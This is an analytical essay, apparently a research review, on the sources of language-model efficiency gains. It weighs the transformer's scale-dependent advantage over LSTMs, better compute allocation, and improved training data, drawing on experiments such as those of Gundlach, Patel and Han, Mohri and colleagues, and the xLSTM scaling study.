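Gundlach and colleagues divide the 3,360-fold gain into three factors. Switching from the LSTM to a 2017-style transformer contributes a factor of 352, assuming that developers split compute between parameters and text as Kaplan and colleagues advised in 2020. Switching to the split that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022 contributes 3.7. The remaining factor, 2.6, covers everything else in the estimate, including an assumed 2-fold gain from mixture of experts. Gundlach and colleagues leave out data and tokenizers because they consider the available estimates too uncertain.

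| | 2023, revised version | 2023, first version | 2025, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer with the 2020 division of compute | 352 | 725 | 846 |
| Better division of compute | 3.7 | 3.7 | nearly 10 |
| Other changes | 2.6 | 2.6 | about 2.6 |
| Total | 3,360 | 6,930 | 21,400 |
| Log share of the transformer | 72% | 74% | 68% |

In the revised column, the better division of compute has a log share of 16% and the other changes have 12%. The two scale-dependent factors together make up 88%. Gundlach and colleagues report that these two factors still make up most of the gains they accounted for across the alternatives they tested.

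The revision halved the transformer's gain but barely changed its share, because the total gain fell by a similar proportion. Very small differences in slope can change the transformer's gain this much. When extrapolating from the largest runs to the 2023 budget, lowering the LSTM's exponent by about 0.003 would double it.

The assumed 2-fold gain for mixture of experts may also be too low. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 analysis by the research group Forethought, cites two studies in which this gain grew with compute, reaching 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. With a 7-fold gain, the revised total would be nearly 12,000-fold and the original transformer's share would fall to about 63%. Mixture of experts is also an architectural change, so architecture's overall share would rise.

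The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Including the estimates for training text and tokenizers raises it to about 17,000. That is close to 22,000, but the observational total is so uncertain that many other reconstructions would match it too.

### The gain from a better division of compute

Kaplan allocation is the 2020 rule for dividing compute, and Chinchilla allocation is the 2022 rule, which uses more text. Gundlach and colleagues compared the two by assuming that the Chinchilla formula for loss is correct and calculating how much compute a developer would waste by following the older rule. They did not train any models for this comparison.

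In terms of total compute, they write the Kaplan rule as

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ · C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ · C^0.27.

With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a developer who follows this rule trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens, which is very little text for a model of that size. The Chinchilla formula gives a penalty of 0.09 for the model's finite size and 0.43 for the limited text, for a total reducible loss of about 0.53. According to the formula, the best division of the same budget is about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens, with a reducible loss of 0.43.

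The smallest well-divided budget that could reach 0.53 is about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Dividing 1.3 × 10²² FLOP by this budget gives a compute-equivalent gain of 3.7.

The gain depends strongly on scale. At around 10¹⁹ FLOP the two rules give nearly the same model, so switching between them saves almost nothing. Above that budget they diverge. The gain is a little over 9 at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the typical budget for 2025, and at extremely large budgets it would grow roughly with the square root of compute. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their rule to small models, left out some parameters when counting model size, and kept the warm-up period at the start of training at a fixed length. Later studies found that these choices distorted the rule's exponents.

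Abandoning the Kaplan rule changes only how large developers make the network and how long they train it, so the gain comes from scaling policy. Only developers who had followed the rule could benefit. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats the change as the correction of a badly chosen setting, separate from the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM.

One could therefore argue for crediting the transformer with the whole 88%. At 2023 budgets, a well-trained transformer would have been about 1,300 times as efficient as an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues reduce this to 352 because they assume that developers were wasting some of the advantage, and the factor of 3.7 then restores it. But the LSTM in their comparison already has the best division of compute, so whether the transformer gets the whole 88% is a choice about how to divide credit between an invention and the knowledge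 of how to use it.

Ho and colleagues calculated the two- to fourfold gain in their preprint in a similar way, getting 1.75-fold for models of GPT-2's scale and 4-fold for models of PaLM's. For the compute PaLM used, about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the formula from Gundlach and colleagues gives a gain of about 25-fold. Their factor of 3.7 is close to the 4-fold estimate, but they calculated it for a model trained with almost 200 times less compute than PaLM.

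PaLM's training suggests that 25 is higher than the actual gain. With PaLM's budget, the Kaplan rule as Gundlach and colleagues write it would require 2.3 trillion parameters and only 180 billion tokens. Google instead trained a model with 540 billion parameters on about 780 billion tokens. According to the Chinchilla formula, that model's loss could have been reached with 3.6 times less compute, a factor close to Ho and colleagues' estimate. Developers may never have followed the Kaplan rule as closely as the calculation assumes. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how developers chose the sizes of many of these models, and that their calculation is not causal evidence.

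The convention for stating gains matters here as well. To match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a 2017-style transformer would need only about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and at that budget the better division of compute is worth only about 15%. With the LSTM's budget held fixed, almost all of the total gain of about 600-fold would come from the transformer and the later changes, and the transformer's log share would be above 80%. The smaller total makes the observational record harder to explain, but the transformer accounts for an even larger share of that total.

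### The choice of reference algorithm

When a gain grows with scale, the older method chosen for comparison determines the measured rate of progress. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers. Their design stays the same from year to year, and only the training budget grows, in line with the historical trend.

These models become 63% more efficient every year when measured against an LSTM. But their gain over a dense transformer, in which every token uses all the parameters, stays at 2-fold from year to year, so by that measure their rate of progress is zero.

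The 63% follows from the difference in slope. Each year the budget grows 4.1-fold, so the gain over the LSTM is multiplied by 4.1 raised to the power (α_new/α_old − 1). With the exponents from the revised paper, the gain grows 59% a year for the 2017-style transformer and 73% for the modern one. It would no longer grow if developers stopped increasing their budgets.

The measured rate of progress depends on the reference model. Against a transformer that follows Kaplan allocation, the rate would change over time, because that rule wastes a negligible amount of compute at some budgets and a large amount at others. And if the advantage of mixture of experts grows with compute, as the studies that Forethought cites suggest, the rate against a dense transformer would not be zero either.

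An LSTM is a sensible reference for a historical question, such as how much compute developers have saved since they abandoned recurrent networks. It is much less useful for forecasting. A forecaster who extends a rate of 63% a year into the future learns how much further LSTMs would fall behind, but not whether next year's model will need less compute than this year's to do the same thing. Gundlach and colleagues stress that a large measured rate of progress from a fixed starting point is compatible with no improvement on current models.

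### One invention at growing budgets

The broader claim is that one invention, used with more and more compute, produced much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady series of inventions. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory where most of the researchers work, wrote in a summary of the first version that apparent algorithmic progress may be "driven by compute scaling rather than many incremental innovations."

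For example, in the first version's totals, the accounted gain over the LSTM rises from 6,930 in 2023 to 21,400 in 2025, even though the list of innovations is the same in both years. An observer who measured the efficiency of typical models relative to LSTMs in both years would see a threefold improvement and might credit it to two years of research.

By the revised numbers, the transformer's gain at typical budgets was 77-fold in 2017, and the total gain by 2023 was 3,360-fold, about 44 times larger. That increase is the product of three factors: 4.6 from growth in the transformer's own advantage, 3.7 from better division of compute, and 2.6 from other changes. If models had never used Kaplan allocation, the transformer's advantage would have grown 17-fold between 2017 and 2023. On this account, about three-quarters of the progress after 2017, on a log scale, required larger budgets but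 no new network design.

Holding the compute budget fixed removes most of the trend. Using the first version's results, Forethought compares the 21,400-fold efficiency gain for 2017–2025 with a gain of only 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency doubles about every seven months in the first case and about every thirteen in the second. Even the slower rate misleadingly suggests gradual improvement, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain came at once with the transformer. The other changes improved efficiency 2.6-fold over the eight years, a doubling roughly every six years.

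A university group or a small company with a constant budget would thus have seen one large jump from architecture, followed by very slow improvement. Laboratories that kept increasing their budgets would have gained much more from the same published invention. Gundlach and colleagues infer that algorithmic progress has favored developers with more compute.

Ho and colleagues' main fit uses a single slope for all architectures, so it would tend to treat such a growing advantage as progress over time. But the publication date still improved their predictions when they gave transformers their own exponents, which is evidence against the strongest version of the claim.

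Comparisons at a fixed score support the same conclusion, because they exclude the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM. Ho and colleagues found a 12-month halving time for Megatron-LM, which amounts to a 16-fold gain over four years. That is much more than the 2.6-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues allow for their other changes.

Their longer list can account for nearly all of it. Multiplying the 2.6-fold gain by the estimates of up to 3-fold for training text and 1.68-fold for tokenizers gives a gain of up to about 13-fold. The researchers took the largest factor, the one for training text, from other studies and did not test it.

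## The view that better data mattered more than better models

Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from better training text at 3-fold at most, but some researchers think it is much larger. In their view, developers have changed the transformer only modestly since its early years, and most of the progress since then has come from the text they train it on.

### Millidge's argument

Forecasters usually divide AI progress into growth in compute and a remainder, which they call algorithmic progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that a large part of this remainder comes from better data rather than better algorithms. Writing from experience in the field, he can name few recent algorithmic changes with a massive effect. The main ones are reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and "mid-training", a stage between pre-training and final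 tuning, and both depend heavily on having the right data. He regards recent refinements to network architecture as minor.

Millidge's clearest example compares two families of open models, Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 and Alibaba's Qwen3 from 2025. He says their architectures and training setups are practically identical, yet Qwen3 is vastly better. He thinks Llama 2's developers would have needed many orders of magnitude more compute to match Qwen3, even with an unlimited supply of the same kind of text. Llama 2's training data was mostly loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's also included large amounts of synthetic text (text written by other models), including mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

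Millidge uses "high quality" to mean close to the tasks that people want a model to perform or, more cynically, close to the tests. He compares the result to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores. Newer models do better partly because developers have prepared them for questions like those in the tests. Llama 2 would probably still do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, which the tests don't cover.

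However, Millidge describes his essay's evidence as "theoretically just vibes," and the example doesn't hold compute fixed. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion, so training a Qwen3 model took roughly 18 times the compute of a Llama 2 model of the same size. Some of the improvement must come from the extra compute.

He also points to how much AI laboratories spend on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training examples, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from large AI laboratories. The laboratories pay doctors and other experts to write questions with worked answers, and they buy replicas of popular websites in which models can practice. This spending is good evidence that developers find such data valuable, but it doesn't show how much training compute the data saves. Much of the data is also used in the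 stages after pre-training, which Ho and colleagues and Gundlach and colleagues left out of their estimates.

Patel (2026), in *The Data Black Hole at the Center of AI*, points out that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Patel reasons that a competitor can collect a leading model's answers through its public interface but cannot copy its architecture or training tricks that way, so data must be the main driver. But architectural ideas also spread, through papers and openly released models, and the transformer has been public since 2017. Such fast catch-up is about as likely if the important architectural ideas are already common knowledge as it is if data is the main driver.

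### Distillation and the boundary between data and algorithms

In Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, Anson Ho largely accepts Millidge's case and considers synthetic data and distillation its strongest part. In distillation, developers train a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". An early example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, a 2018 transformer, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. That looks like a more than 30-fold gain in training efficiency.

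Distillation's compute saving depends on leaving out the teacher's training. Training BERT and then DistilBERT took about 3% more compute than training BERT alone, so the first student saved no training compute. Researchers usually count only the student's compute, and Ho warns that this makes measured progress look faster. He adds that distillation lets developers reach an existing level of capability with less compute but doesn't give access to a higher one. It therefore better explains small, low-compute models than advances at the frontier, although developers may sometimes distill frontier models too. Some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find very fast progress, so Ho is unsure whether distillation fully accounts for it.

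There is also disagreement about whether better data counts as an algorithmic improvement. In the comments on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, one reader would count synthetic text because better algorithms produce it, citing AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go entirely from games against itself. Filtered web text could count too, since a program does the filtering. This choice affects how much progress is credited to data and how much to algorithms, but it matters less for the contribution of architecture, because neither a filter nor a teacher model changes the design of the network.

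### Loss and benchmark scores as yardsticks

Comparing the gains from data and models requires a measure that works for both. Loss works well when two models learn from the same text, but it can be misleading when they don't. Suppose text X is a random string of 90% As and 10% Bs, while text Y has equal numbers of each. A perfect model of X assigns A a probability of 0.9, and a perfect model of Y assigns it 0.5.

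| | Loss on X | Loss on Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on X | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| Model trained on Y | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If each model takes a test on its own kind of text, the X model has the lower loss, but only because X is easier to predict. If both take the same test, the winner is whichever model trained on that kind of text. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, give the general rule. For a perfect model of a training corpus Q, the loss on test text P is

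H(P) + KL(P‖Q).

H(P) is the unpredictability of the test text, and KL(P‖Q) measures how much the training text differs from it. So a corpus can lower the loss by resembling the test text, whether or not the model learns anything more useful from it.

This limits what the two main estimates of the transformer's contribution can show about data. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same web text, so their experiment could not measure gains from better text. Ho and colleagues used models with many different training sets, but scored them on Wikipedia and newspaper text. Training on a corpus full of mathematics problems or multiple-choice questions might barely help a model predict such text. A commenter in *We run out of data in 2028-2031*, an online discussion of Millidge's essay, makes a similar point. One of Gundlach's coauthors replies that their measure covers only loss,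 and that many specific changes have each produced specific abilities that are hard to measure in the same units.

The alternative is to give the models tasks and count correct answers. This is closer to what users care about, and it makes gains from data visible. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a rough example with nanochat, a recent small model that matches GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests at about one six-hundredth of the cost. The essay attributes a factor of 8 to better text, a factor of 5 to better learning algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and more efficient use of it, though these factors are guesses that were not checked in detail.

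Such guesses are hard to check because two existing models rarely differ in only one respect. Another commenter on the essay found that DeepMind's Gopher models, from 2021, needed only about a tenth of the compute to match two open model families from 2023 on a test of commonsense reasoning. The difference could be due to undisclosed skill in training, but it could equally be due to books, since Gopher's training collection had about 20 times as much text from books as the one used for the other two families.

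DataComp-LM, a 2024 project, isolated the effect of data by fixing the training recipe and letting researchers choose the text from a pool of 240 trillion tokens of web pages. The organizers' selection, DCLM-Baseline, contains about 3.8 trillion tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B on average across 53 language tasks, with 6.6 times less compute.

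Part of that ratio comes from how the developers divided their compute between model size and training data. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, far more than is efficient for its size, because a small model is cheap to run afterwards. Correcting for this division in both models with the Chinchilla formula reduces the ratio from 6.6 to about 4. That is still a large gain, although the two models differ in more than their training text. Because the project used a fixed recipe, it also could not compare the value of better text with that of better models.

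### Seven model recipes and seven corpora

Millidge proposed training a 2022 and a 2025 model recipe on both 2022 and 2025 text, with the same compute, to see where the gains came from. He expected most of them to come from the text. In September 2026, Patel and Han published an experiment of this kind covering 2019 to 2025.

For each year they chose one published model recipe and one public corpus. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the corpora run from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. According to *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025), the English part of UltraFineWeb has about a trillion tokens selected from the larger FineWeb collection.

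Patel and Han trained combinations of these recipes and corpora at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they tried different model sizes and chose the one with the lowest loss on held-out text from the same corpus. Loss is safe to use here because the models in each comparison learned from the same text. They then scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten relatively easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. They calculated compute-equivalent gains from these scores, holding the budget of the older recipe or corpus fixed.

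At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better text contributed a factor of 12.0 and better model recipes contributed a factor of 3.7. The table also shows Patel and Han's yearly rates.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Yearly gain | Error bar | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model recipe | 1.24 | 1.19 to 1.29 | 3.7 |
| Training text | 1.51 | 1.45 to 1.57 | 12.0 |
| Both together | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 | about 15 |

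If the first two gains multiplied, they would total 44-fold, and better text would account for 66% of that on a log scale. But when Patel and Han compared the 2019 model and text directly with the 2025 model and text, they found a gain of only 1.57-fold per year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Even the upper end of the error bar gives only about 20-fold. The separate gains therefore overlap considerably, and a precise log share would be misleading. The ranking is clearer, since better text alone was worth about three times as much compute as better recipes alone.

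Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent. At 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, they trained all 49 combinations and modeled each OLMES score as an average plus one effect for the recipe and another for the corpus. This sum explained 88% of the variance in the scores. They trained each combination only once, so they could not separate random noise from any interaction between recipe and corpus in the remaining 12%.

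The 88% applies to points on the tests, so it doesn't conflict with the overlap in compute. The same gain in points is worth a larger compute multiplier where scores rise slowly with compute than where they rise steeply. The gains from two improvements can therefore add up in points even if their compute multipliers don't multiply together. The 88% also doesn't measure the importance of data, because it combines the effects of recipes and corpora.

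The experiment supports Millidge's conclusion better than his explanation. Most of the corpora are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Patel and Han did not test synthetic text, expert-written examples or distillation, which are central to Millidge and Ho's case. These could have added further gains, but the 12-fold result mainly reflects better selection and cleaning of text that was already on the web.

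### Training text that resembles the test

The choice of OLMES may have favored the newer corpora. Most modern filters rely on a classifier, a small program that learns to distinguish a sample of good documents from ordinary web text and then scores every page. The sample often resembles exam material. For the DataComp-LM selection, the organizers used answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, and a set of instructions and responses. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on small models by the group that developed UltraFineWeb, lists similar sources for its classifier, along with educational materials and synthetic textbook-style text.

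To study how such filters work, Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections of web text and tested them on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that is also part of OLMES. Accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter, but the models did not keep getting better at predicting the supposedly ideal documents. For most samples of these documents, the loss fell at first and then rose again, and for two samples the strictest filters gave a higher loss than no filter at all.

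The reason lies in what the classifier measures. An ideal classifier gives document x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x)),

where the two probabilities describe how common such a document is in the good sample and on the ordinary web. A document that is equally common in both scores 0.5, however typical it is of the good sample. One that is four times as common in the good sample scores 0.8, even if it is rare in both. A strict filter therefore keeps documents that are unlike the ordinary web, and Nait Saada and colleagues found that these tend to lie closer to the benchmark questions. The best sample of all for raising ARC-Easy scores was ARC-Easy itself.

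One of Patel and Han's results shows how much the choice of test can matter. Models trained on the Pile, a mixture of 22 sources that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did much worse than models trained on the older and far smaller OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that little of what a model learns from patents or code carries over to multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and they expect tests of coding or problem-solving to give very different numbers. The choice of test also changed how the model recipes ranked. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the recipe of GPT-NeoX, an open model from 2022, scored below GPT-2's on OLMES but had a lower loss on educational web text.

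If people mostly want models that answer questions, then text that improves question-answering is better text, and a gain on OLMES is a real gain. But a 12-fold gain on question-answering doesn't imply that the newer text would save as much compute on other tasks.

### Data and models at larger budgets

Patel and Han's largest runs were small. By the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, the best model for 10¹⁹ FLOP has around 290 million parameters and needs about 6 billion tokens, which is less than OpenWebText contains. The experiment therefore measured how useful each token was, but not the benefit of the newer corpora's larger size. With a hundred times the compute, the best model would need 58 billion tokens, and a developer with only OpenWebText would have to repeat it more than six times. The newer corpora could therefore become more valuable as compute budgets grow.

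Strict filtering seems to become less valuable as the training budget grows. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a pool of 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text with five filtered versions of it, the loosest of which kept about half the tokens and the strictest about 2%. They trained models of several sizes for many passes over the text. The unfiltered pool went from being the worst choice at small budgets to the best at the largest. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, seemed unlikely ever to do better with the unfiltered pool than with most of the filtered versions. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better with the unfiltered pool once they had trained for long enough.

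They measured loss on three other collections of text: C4, an educational collection and a synthetic one. All three are much cleaner than the raw web, which should have helped the filtered versions. This makes the unfiltered pool's better result more convincing.

One explanation is that a small model has to use some of its limited capacity on the junk, while a large one can learn the junk separately and still have room for the rest. Mohri and colleagues tested this by adding documents with their words in random order to the training data. The smallest model got worse. A model with 330 million parameters, given enough training, did better with the shuffled documents than without them, except when there was eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text. In that case, its loss was still falling when training stopped. A model can still learn from shuffled documents which words tend to occur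 together.

The strictest filter also left only about 14 million of the original 670 million tokens, so a long training run had to repeat them hundreds of times. The results therefore show that long training eventually exhausts the useful text in a strictly filtered dataset, but they don't show that raw web pages would beat an equally large supply of filtered ones.

Larger pools of raw data need much more compute to beat filtered data. For a model with a billion parameters, the raw pool needed about one pass to beat a standard filter when the pool had 670 million tokens, three passes at 2 billion, and ten at 10 billion. Extrapolating from these results, Mohri and colleagues estimate that the full pool of 240 trillion tokens would beat the same filter at around 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pre-training runs so far. They expect filtering to remain important wherever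 compute is limited. These results suggest that the advantage of filtering shrinks gradually as compute grows, and that the 12-fold gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP is a poor guide to its size at 10²⁵. Forethought cites the study as evidence that some improvements lose value with scale.

Small experiments can also undervalue better models. Patel and Han argue that much of the work on models since 2019 was meant to make larger compute budgets usable, rather than to save operations at a fixed budget. Large runs can fail because parameter updates become too big or too small, or because the chips run out of memory. Some of OLMo-2's changes to normalization prevent such failures, but small, mostly stable models benefit little from them. Other inventions, such as FlashAttention, make the same operations run faster on chips, which doesn't change the FLOP count.

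All the models used GPT-2's tokenizer and read at most 2,048 tokens at a time, so the experiment could not measure gains from better tokenizers or from designs that handle long texts well. Patel and Han tuned only one training setting closely, the peak learning rate, and for OLMo-2 they used the values its developers had published for small models. They think the true uncertainty about the model recipes is larger than the error bars suggest. Poor tuning of the older recipes could have inflated the 3.7-fold gain by making OLMo-2 look better in comparison.

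### A comparison that begins with a transformer

All seven of Patel and Han's recipes are transformers, so their experiment did not test the switch from LSTMs. The conclusion that data mattered more than models therefore does not contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who credit the transformer with most of the gain up to 2023.

Both results can therefore be right. Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves imply that, at 10¹⁹ FLOP, an LSTM would need more than 100 times the compute to match a 2017-style transformer. In the years that followed, better text could still have contributed more than better models, with a 12-fold gain from text and a 3.7-fold gain from models. If the transformer's gain was closer to Ho and colleagues' estimate of 7-fold, better text may have contributed more than the transformer itself. Patel and Han's data don't show which of these is true. The gains are also measured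 differently, the transformer's by loss and the text's by test scores. Training an LSTM on both OpenWebText and UltraFineWeb, and scoring it on OLMES, would put the two on the same scale.

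## Does the transformer's advantage keep growing with compute?

Most of the transformer's estimated gain lies outside the range anyone has tested. The largest LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues trained took about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and at that budget they estimate from their fits that the transformer is about 14 times as efficient as the LSTM. They get gains in the hundreds or thousands by extending the fitted lines another five orders of magnitude, to the typical budget of 2023.

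Forethought considers the paper good evidence that scale-dependent algorithms are very important, but Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, objects that it involves "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude." He adds that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale. A gap that widens between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ FLOP might stop widening at 10¹⁹.

### How much the slope matters

The gain grows with compute because the modern transformer has a larger exponent (0.093) than the LSTM (0.067), a gap of 0.026. In an appendix, Gundlach and colleagues recalculated the 3,360-fold total for 2023 with this gap 25% narrower or wider. They did this in two ways, which gave very different results.

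| What changes | Total with a narrower gap | Total with a wider gap |
|---|---|---|
| The exponent, with the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP kept at its measured value | 485 | 35,860 |
| The exponent only | 17 | 2,160,000 |

Changing the LSTM's exponent by 0.0065 in either direction, while keeping the transformer's fixed, closely reproduces both ranges. The ranges differ because the line turns around a different point in each. In the formula A·C^−α, changing α without changing A turns the line around C = 1, where C^−α equals 1 for any α. That budget of 1 FLOP is 16 orders of magnitude below the smallest one in the fit, so even a slight turn moves the line a long way at the budgets tested. With an exponent of 0.0735, the LSTM's reducible loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP would fall from about 3.4 to 2.6. That is lower than the modern transformer's 2.8, but the LSTM did clearly worse in the experiment. The 17-fold and 2.16-million-fold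 totals are therefore both based on LSTM curves that contradict the measurements.

The first test also adjusts A, so the line still passes through the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP and changes mainly where it is extrapolated. Its range, from 485 to 35,860, is a better guide to the uncertainty, although the 25% error is assumed, not estimated. The transformer's log share varies much less than the total. If the other factors stay at 3.7 and 2.6, the share is about 64% at the lower end of this range and 78% at the upper end.

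The fit itself looks far more precise. The 95% confidence interval for the LSTM's exponent is 0.067 ± 0.001, and varying the exponent within it would move the total only between about 2,400 and 4,700. But the interval reflects only how closely the points follow a straight line within the tested range. The line could bend at larger budgets, and better-tuned LSTMs might have followed a different one. Many of the points also come from the same few training runs, so they are not independent, and even the statistical error is probably larger than 0.001. Gundlach and colleagues expect tuning, the dataset and the assumed irreducible loss to matter more than the fitting error. Of these three, the assumed irreducible loss seems the least serious, since values from 1.6 to 2.2 had relatively little effect on their results.

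*Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) recommends judging a scaling law by how well it predicts larger runs, not only by how well it fits the runs that produced it. Gundlach and colleagues unintentionally ran such a test when they added larger LSTMs in their revision. The total fell from 6,930 to 3,360, so the first estimate is well outside the range implied by the new fitting error.

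### The LSTM baseline

The slope also depends on how well the LSTMs represent what recurrent networks could do. Using passages of only 128 tokens clearly helped the LSTMs, because their weakness on later tokens matters little in passages that short. Kaplan and colleagues found that, in passages of 1,024 tokens, larger transformers improved more steeply from the early tokens to the later ones. If larger transformers get more out of earlier text and LSTMs cannot, longer passages should widen the gap and make it grow faster with compute.

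A second choice worked against the LSTMs. During training, a network learns from an error by tracing it back through the calculations that led to it. The transformers could trace errors back through all 128 tokens, but Gundlach and colleagues limited the LSTMs to 32, a common way to save memory and time. The LSTMs could still carry information further than that, but they received no direct signal about which information was worth keeping that long. This probably overstates the transformer's advantage, and the effect may grow with network size if larger networks benefit more from distant text.

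The use of a single LSTM layer is harder to judge. It seems fair within the tested range, because two-layer LSTMs did worse and had a flatter slope. But the transformers gained layers as they grew, up to 16 in the largest, while the LSTMs only became wider. Few developers with 10²² FLOP available would have built a single-layer LSTM. If deeper LSTMs overtake shallow ones at larger sizes, perhaps with the shortcut connections between layers that transformers use, the single-layer trend overstates the transformer's advantage there.

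The published settings also imply that most of the LSTMs' parameters were in the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In the largest LSTM, this table held about 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters, leaving only 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. The largest transformer had about 16 million parameters outside its table. Kaplan and colleagues found that including the table in the parameter count obscures the scaling trend, and they left one-layer transformers out of their compute fits. As an LSTM becomes wider, its recurrent layer grows with the square of the width, but the table grows only in proportion to it. The recurrent layer of a very large LSTM would therefore use a larger share of the compute than it did in the experiment, and the LSTM's scaling slope could be steeper or flatter.

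Limited tuning probably also favored the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of 11 widths, using only 5% of the recommended amount of text in each trial. These trials stopped at a width of 256, so the four largest LSTMs, with widths from 288 to 384, used learning rates extrapolated from smaller networks. If those rates were poor, they raised the largest LSTMs' loss and made the LSTM's scaling line too flat. The researchers acknowledge that thorough tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's scaling. The field took years to find good ways to scale transformers. Gundlach and colleagues also note that SGD, a simple optimizer, long seemed inherently worse for transformers than the standard one, until other researchers found settings that nearly closed the gap.

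### Earlier evidence on architecture and slope

Before this experiment, the evidence on whether architecture changes the slope was mixed. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) measured how error falls as the training set grows in several areas of machine learning. Within each area, better architectures and optimizers lowered the whole curve but didn't change its exponent, which determines how steep it is. This is the strongest early evidence against a growing gain. But the paper appeared only six months after the one that introduced the transformer, so its comparisons are probably weak evidence about the transformer in particular. It also measured the effect of more data, not more compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite a later study of machine translation, *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022), which also found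 little change in exponents across architectures.

By contrast, Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, trained transformers and LSTMs to predict speech signals. They varied both model size and the amount of training data over two orders of magnitude, and estimated the irreducible loss along with the exponents. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the transformers had a steeper slope than the LSTMs. This is the closest precedent for Gundlach and colleagues' own result, but it comes from speech rather than text.

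Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, compared ten architectures, including the transformer, several variants of it, and networks built on convolutions or simple feed-forward layers. The best architecture at one size was not always the best at another, so some of the scaling curves cross and must differ in slope somewhere. This supports the idea that architecture affects scaling, but it doesn't establish the slope for LSTMs.

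*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) provides the one other estimate of the gain at an intermediate budget. Gundlach and colleagues report that it puts the gain from switching to transformers at 20- to 50-fold at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. Their own lines for the 2017-style transformer give about 40-fold if the LSTM's budget is fixed at that level, which is within this range. If the transformer's budget is fixed there instead, they give about 130-fold, which is 2.6 to 6.5 times higher than the other estimate.

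### Recurrent networks that keep up with transformers

Since 2025, several groups have trained recurrent networks with close to the amount of compute used for real language models. The largest comparison with transformers is in *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025). The xLSTM is a redesigned LSTM with a much larger memory, and the version used in the paper can process all positions of a training text in parallel. Like a transformer, it has many layers that alternate between combining information across tokens and processing each token separately, but it uses a recurrent memory instead of attention.

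They trained 292 transformers and 380 xLSTMs with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, on budgets from 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. This range includes the typical 2023 budget, so comparing the architectures at that budget requires no extrapolation. The xLSTM had a lower loss at every budget. The exponents were nearly equal, at 0.047 to 0.050 for the transformer and 0.046 to 0.047 for the xLSTM, depending on the number of training tokens per parameter.

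These exponents are lower than Gundlach and colleagues' because Beck and colleagues fitted the whole loss without subtracting an irreducible part. The ratio between two architectures' exponents, which determines how fast the gain grows, is still roughly comparable between the studies. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiment, ten times the compute more than doubles the transformer's gain over the LSTM. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the transformer starts behind the xLSTM, and ten times the compute improves its relative position by only about 5 to 16%, much of which could be due to rounding alone.

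Some of the xLSTM's lead may come from the setup. Several of the researchers work at NXAI, the company that develops the architecture, and they trained both kinds of model with a recipe derived from an earlier xLSTM. Passages of 8,192 tokens also make attention take a large share of a transformer's compute, especially in small models. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, that share would be about 40% in a transformer with 24 layers and a width of 1,024. But the xLSTM also did better with passages of 2,048 tokens. And a modest bias in tuning could hide a difference in slope as large as the one between the LSTM and the transformer only if the bias grew with compute.

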